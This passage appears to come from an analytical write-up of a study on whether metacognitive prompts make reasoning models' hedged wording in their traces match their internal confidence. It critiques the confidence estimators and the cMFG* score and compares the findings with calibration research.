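**DeepConf** averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities of the five most probable next tokens at each position. It then averages the results over the step, divides by 8 and caps the value at 1. When one token is almost certain, the other four have tiny probabilities, so the average is high. Five tokens at 20% each give 0.20, the lowest value the formula allows. One token at 96% and four at 1% give only 0.46. The study subtracts these values from decisiveness, which is defined as a probability, but the values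 themselves aren't probabilities. Gani and colleagues chose the number 8 to fit the range they saw in early experiments. Dividing by 10 would lower every uncapped value by a fifth and change the faithfulness scores.

**Sampling consistency** is closest to the original method. It keeps the prompt and all earlier steps fixed and has the model write ten continuations of up to 200 tokens each. A small language model judges whether each continuation is consistent with the original step, and the share that are consistent is the confidence. To save computing time, the researchers do this for at most 20 steps per trace. Ten continuations give a noisier estimate than the 20 used in the original method. If a step's true rate of agreement is 0.7, this noise means that even perfectly faithful wording would score only about 0.89, which may partly explain why sampling gives the lowest faithfulness scores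 of the three methods.

The confidence estimates can differ for the same text. One trace on a legal question had an average decisiveness of 0.565. DeepConf gave a confidence of 0.676 and a faithfulness of 0.870, RCC gave 0.726 and 0.747, and sampling gave 0.880 and 0.615. The trace included the words "I'm uncertain", yet most continuations from the same point agreed with it.

Across all steps, the rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence was 0.445 for DeepConf, 0.210 for RCC and 0.163 for sampling. DeepConf's higher correlation could come partly from the wording itself. Many next words are plausible in hesitant prose, so wording that the judge rates as unsure may also flatten the token probabilities.

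High sampling confidence can also come from a simple mistake. The two models in the prompt experiment had to work out where a character called Charles in a short story would look for a logbook. QwQ-32B answered wrongly after three steps, with a sampling confidence of 1.000. DeepSeek-R1-8B took 147 steps to answer correctly, and its confidence was 0.535. Long reasoning has more places where a continuation could differ, even if the model would nearly always reach the same answer.

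### What cMFG* changes

Reasoning traces often span only part of the confidence range, which would leave some of cMFG's bins empty. Gani and colleagues therefore use cMFG*, which covers only the range between a model's least and most confident traces.

They sort the traces by confidence and divide them into bins with equal numbers of traces. Each bin's average faithfulness then counts in proportion to the width of the bin on the confidence scale:

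cMFG* = sum of (width × average faithfulness) / sum of widths

Here is an invented example with 1,000 traces in four bins of 250.

| Confidence | Width | Average faithfulness | Share of the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50–0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 50% |
| 0.70–0.76 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 15% |
| 0.76–0.80 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 10% |
| 0.80–0.90 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 25% |

The cMFG* is 0.705, compared with 0.75 for a simple average. Like cMFG, cMFG* gives extra weight to the less common levels of confidence, but none of its bins are empty.

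One weakness of the new score is that a single trace can change it greatly, because the outermost bins extend to the most extreme traces. If one of the 1,000 traces in the example had a confidence of 0.10, the lowest bin would become 0.60 wide and the score would drop to about 0.65.

Wording that ignores confidence also scores higher when the range of confidence is narrow. Suppose confidence is spread evenly from 0.6 to 0.9 across a model's traces and doesn't vary within a trace. Always sounding certain would score 0.75, and wording every step like "probably" would score 0.91. With the full range from 0 to 1, these wordings would score 0.50 and 0.71. The paper describes scores between 0.64 and 0.78 as a moderate ability to match wording to confidence, but a model with no such ability could score that high. The scores also can't be compared directly with those from 2025.

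### The prompt experiment

DeepSeek-R1-8B is a small model that learned to reason from traces generated by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. QwQ-32B was trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The five datasets are AIME (competition maths), SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions), HLE (expert questions from many fields), LegalBench (legal reasoning) and MuSR (reasoning about short stories). The experiment uses 1,000 questions from each dataset, except AIME (933) and MuSR (756).

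Each model answered with no uncertainty prompt, with the perception prompt, and with the perception prompt plus the MetSens+Hedge system prompt. The last three columns of the table give cMFG* for the three confidence estimates.

| Model, dataset and prompt | Accuracy | Decisiveness | RCC | DeepConf | Sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, AIME, no prompt | 0.628 | 0.834 | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.661 |
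| Perception | 0.708 | 0.845 | 0.785 | 0.799 | 0.652 |
| Perception and MetSens+Hedge | 0.772 | 0.852 | 0.780 | 0.797 | 0.662 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, LegalBench, no prompt | 0.762 | 0.666 | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.678 |
| Perception | 0.758 | 0.626 | 0.777 | 0.787 | 0.656 |
| Perception and MetSens+Hedge | 0.821 | 0.754 | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.645 |
| QwQ-32B, MuSR, no prompt | 0.653 | 0.541 | 0.713 | 0.771 | 0.672 |
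| Perception | 0.636 | 0.530 | 0.714 | 0.775 | 0.681 |
| Perception and MetSens+Hedge | 0.663 | 0.534 | 0.722 | 0.774 | 0.682 |

On AIME, DeepSeek-R1-8B's accuracy rose by 14 percentage points with both prompts, while no faithfulness score changed by more than about 0.01. The average changes over all five datasets were smaller.

| Change from no prompt | RCC | DeepConf | Sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
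| DeepSeek-R1-8B, perception | 0.000 | +0.005 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, both prompts | −0.005 | −0.001 | −0.005 |
| QwQ-32B, perception | 0.000 | +0.001 | +0.003 |
| QwQ-32B, both prompts | +0.005 | 0.000 | +0.005 |
| Both models, perception | 0.000 | +0.003 | −0.001 |
| Both models, both prompts | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.000 |

With both prompts, DeepSeek-R1-8B became slightly less faithful by all three estimates, while QwQ-32B became slightly more faithful by two of them. These opposite changes cancel in the average, but they are also very small. Only three of the 60 individual changes exceed 0.02, and all three are declines for DeepSeek-R1-8B on LegalBench. In non-reasoning models, MetaFaith had raised faithfulness by an average of 0.14 over a plain instruction to hedge.

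The paper reports that the prompts improved accuracy, but this is mainly true of DeepSeek-R1-8B. Its average accuracy rose by 0.026 with the perception prompt and by 0.055 with both prompts, compared with changes of −0.001 and +0.006 for QwQ-32B. The limit of 20,380 tokens per output may be one reason. Without a prompt, many of DeepSeek-R1-8B's AIME traces ended close to that limit, so a prompt that shortened them would have let the model finish more answers. But its accuracy also rose by 0.059 on LegalBench, where traces are generally shorter, so the limit can't explain the whole gain.

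### Why the traces barely changed

The prompts hardly affected how confident the reasoning traces sounded. QwQ-32B's average decisiveness fell by 0.006, whether it was given the perception prompt alone or both prompts. DeepSeek-R1-8B's fell by 0.005 with the perception prompt alone and rose by 0.026 with both.

Non-reasoning models usually sound certain unless asked to hedge. These two reasoning models already hedged without being asked, and their decisiveness ranged from 0.54 to 0.83 across the five datasets. If the prompts work mainly by telling models they may hedge, they should help little with a model that already writes "maybe" and "I'm not sure" in its reasoning.

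More hedging might even have made the models' wording less faithful. By the RCC estimate, the models sounded less sure than they were in 65% of examples and more sure in 27%. By DeepConf, the shares were 54% and 31%, and by sampling they were almost equal. The DeepConf and RCC figures depend on how those methods scale confidence, but none of the three shows the strong overconfidence that MetaFaith was designed to correct.

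If a prompt helped a model consult an internal signal, the model should become firmer where it is sure and more hesitant where it isn't. These traces showed no such pattern, which counts against the idea that a claim of high metacognitive sensitivity gives models better access to their own confidence.

Individual traces sometimes improved. In one MuSR story, a photographer's special lenses are kept in a safe, and the question is where a colleague would look for one. Without a prompt, DeepSeek-R1-8B chose the storage area after 11 steps, with a sampling-based faithfulness score of 0.500. With the perception prompt, it took 51 steps, chose the safe and scored 0.613. With both prompts, it took 75 steps, wrote that it was "almost certain" (a phrase from the hedge list) and scored 0.800. The researchers selected this case as an illustration. Over the whole MuSR dataset, the model's accuracy with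 both prompts fell from 0.639 to 0.630, and its sampling score from 0.648 to 0.643.

### Reasoning training and hedging

To find out where all the hedging in traces comes from, Gani and colleagues compared the ordinary versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on SYNTHETIC-1, a collection of maths and science traces written by DeepSeek-R1. Each cell gives the values before and after this training.

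| Model and dataset | Decisiveness | RCC confidence | DeepConf confidence | cMFG*, RCC | cMFG*, DeepConf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME | 0.793, 0.634 | 0.882, 0.881 | 0.775, 0.842 | 0.819, 0.694 | 0.781, 0.664 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SuperGPQA | 0.804, 0.463 | 0.841, 0.888 | 0.739, 0.787 | 0.821, 0.529 | 0.797, 0.602 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME | 0.974, 0.750 | 0.943, 0.927 | 0.964, 0.874 | 0.914, 0.783 | 0.900, 0.767 |
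| Qwen2.5 7B, SuperGPQA | 0.959, 0.584 | 0.911, 0.925 | 0.909, 0.822 | 0.884, 0.642 | 0.854, 0.682 |

The training made Llama sound much less sure on SuperGPQA. Its decisiveness fell from 0.804 to 0.463, while both estimates of its confidence rose slightly. Qwen2.5's DeepConf values fell by about 0.09, but its decisiveness fell by two to four times as much. Faithfulness dropped in every comparison.

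A simple possible explanation is imitation. Another model's reasoning traces show a student model where the teacher wrote "wait" or "maybe", but not how confident the teacher was at that moment. The student can therefore learn to sound careful without learning when doubt is justified.

Scoring whole steps may exaggerate the effect, though. The median output on SuperGPQA grew from about 800 tokens to more than 7,000 for both models, and much of the added text is probably plans, checks and questions, some of which would get low decisiveness scores without being hedges. The high scores before training also call for caution. Qwen2.5 scored 0.914 on AIME because it sounded almost completely certain and its token probabilities were also high. This match counts as faithful by definition, but it doesn't show that the model could express real doubt in words.

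Training on DeepSeek-R1's traces doesn't always reduce faithfulness. DeepSeek-R1-8B, which was trained on them, shares a base model with Qwen3-8B, which had its own reasoning training. By the DeepConf estimate, DeepSeek-R1-8B scored higher for faithfulness than Qwen3-8B on both HLE (0.785 versus 0.546) and LegalBench (0.793 versus 0.586). DeepSeek-R1-8B sounded more confident and had lower token-level confidence than Qwen3-8B, which brought its wording closer to its token-level confidence. The effect of training on the traces seems to depend on the model before that training and on the training it is compared with.

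### How far the null result reaches

The study's clearest limit is that it scored only the traces, while the system prompt asks for hedges in the final answers. A model that followed the prompt exactly could have worded its final answers more faithfully without changing any of these scores.

The researchers also used only one MetSens+Hedge text, while the 2025 experiments averaged results across 20. An unlucky choice of text might hide a small benefit, but probably not one of 0.14.

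A third concern applies only to DeepSeek-R1-8B. The paper notes that developers sometimes discourage system prompts for distilled models (models trained on another model's output) because they can interfere with what the model has learned. But the perception prompt, which is given outside the system prompt, had no effect either. QwQ-32B isn't distilled in this sense, and its scores barely moved.

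All three estimators showed no effect for these traces, even though they measure different things, so the null result doesn't depend on which one is used.

The null result is harder to attribute to reasoning because Gani and colleagues changed the datasets, the judge, the unit of text, the confidence estimates and the dataset score from the 2025 experiments, as well as the type of model. They didn't run the same prompts on a non-reasoning model under the new conditions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct would have suited this test, since MetaFaith had raised its score in 2025 and the new study already used it to examine reasoning training. If the prompts had improved its step-by-step solutions but not those of its reasoning version, the difference would have pointed clearly to reasoning. If they had improved neither, the new tasks or measurements would have been a likelier cause.

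The two models are also small and date from 2025. The prompt experiment covers only these two of the study's seven models.

### Why reasoning models can still be better calibrated

Yoon and colleagues' conclusion seems to contradict this. They compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions, and report that the reasoning models expressed their confidence better in 33 of 36 comparisons. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) likewise summarises recent work as finding that reasoning improved the calibration of stated confidence.

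Yoon and colleagues told each model to solve the question, assess its confidence in the answer, and choose one of ten classes from "almost no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%). They checked how often the answers in each class were correct. On TriviaQA, the calibration error was 0.129 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 0.042 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model with the same base model. The two models had nearly equal accuracy, at 0.718 and 0.727. The non-reasoning model chose one of the top two classes for more than 80% of the questions.

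The count of 33 is slightly off because the appendix shows a fourth exception. On maths questions from MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill-Qwen's calibration error was 0.105 and its counterpart's was 0.094. The main results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, are also identical in every figure, which suggests a copying error. Neither problem changes the general pattern.

The result also held when models chose a phrase without seeing its percentage range. Yoon and colleagues say that reasoning models did better on every measure in this test, but their table has two exceptions, both small differences in calibration error.

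This is factual calibration of a single statement made after the reasoning ends. Suppose a model hedges many steps of its traces at a decisiveness of 0.45, although nine of ten continuations agree with each step. Those steps have a faithfulness of only 0.55. At the end of each trace, the model reports that its answer is "likely" to be right, meaning about 65%, and it is right 65% of the time. The model would be well calibrated by Yoon and colleagues' measure, even though its traces would be unfaithful by Gani and colleagues' measure.

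The hedges in a trace may help the model judge its final answer even when they don't match its confidence in single steps. When Yoon and colleagues removed expressions of uncertainty from R1-Distill-Qwen's traces and asked it for its confidence again, its calibration error on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.109 because it became overconfident. Removing the alternatives and changes of mind raised the error more, to 0.161.

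Telling the model to think about its own confidence mattered much less. Removing that part of the trace raised the error to 0.063 on TriviaQA but lowered it slightly on a second dataset, from 0.195 to 0.187. Considering other answers seems to help more than considering one's own certainty, which fits the failure of the metacognitive prompt. Three examples of such thinking also helped non-reasoning models, reducing GLM-4-32B's calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.150 to 0.029.

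Newer models also have some knowledge of when they are right. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to rate their chances of being right on 100 problems, before and after solving each one. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings after answering separated right from wrong answers fairly well, scoring 0.737 on a measure where 0.5 is chance, but they were badly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.528. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all the study's checks for both properties. The researchers asked for these ratings as numbers, and a model that can produce them may still not put the same information into its prose.

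### Final answers

Prompts may be able to help more in final answers than in traces. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined answers that models gave without being asked to hedge, and found no hedge in 75.3% of the wrong ones. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), so hedges were some indication of error, but there were too few to identify most errors.

No published study appears to have compared the final answers of 2026 reasoning models with and without the perception prompt or a metacognitive system prompt. The closest evidence comes from the conference version of the MetaFaith paper, in which short prompts produced gains for GPT-5, GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those gains were in the models' answers, not their reasoning traces, and they suggest that the ability to reason doesn't by itself stop a model from responding to a request for hedging.

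A direct test would give 2026 reasoning models the same questions with and without each prompt and score only the text after the reasoning trace. It would report the rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence alongside the faithfulness score.
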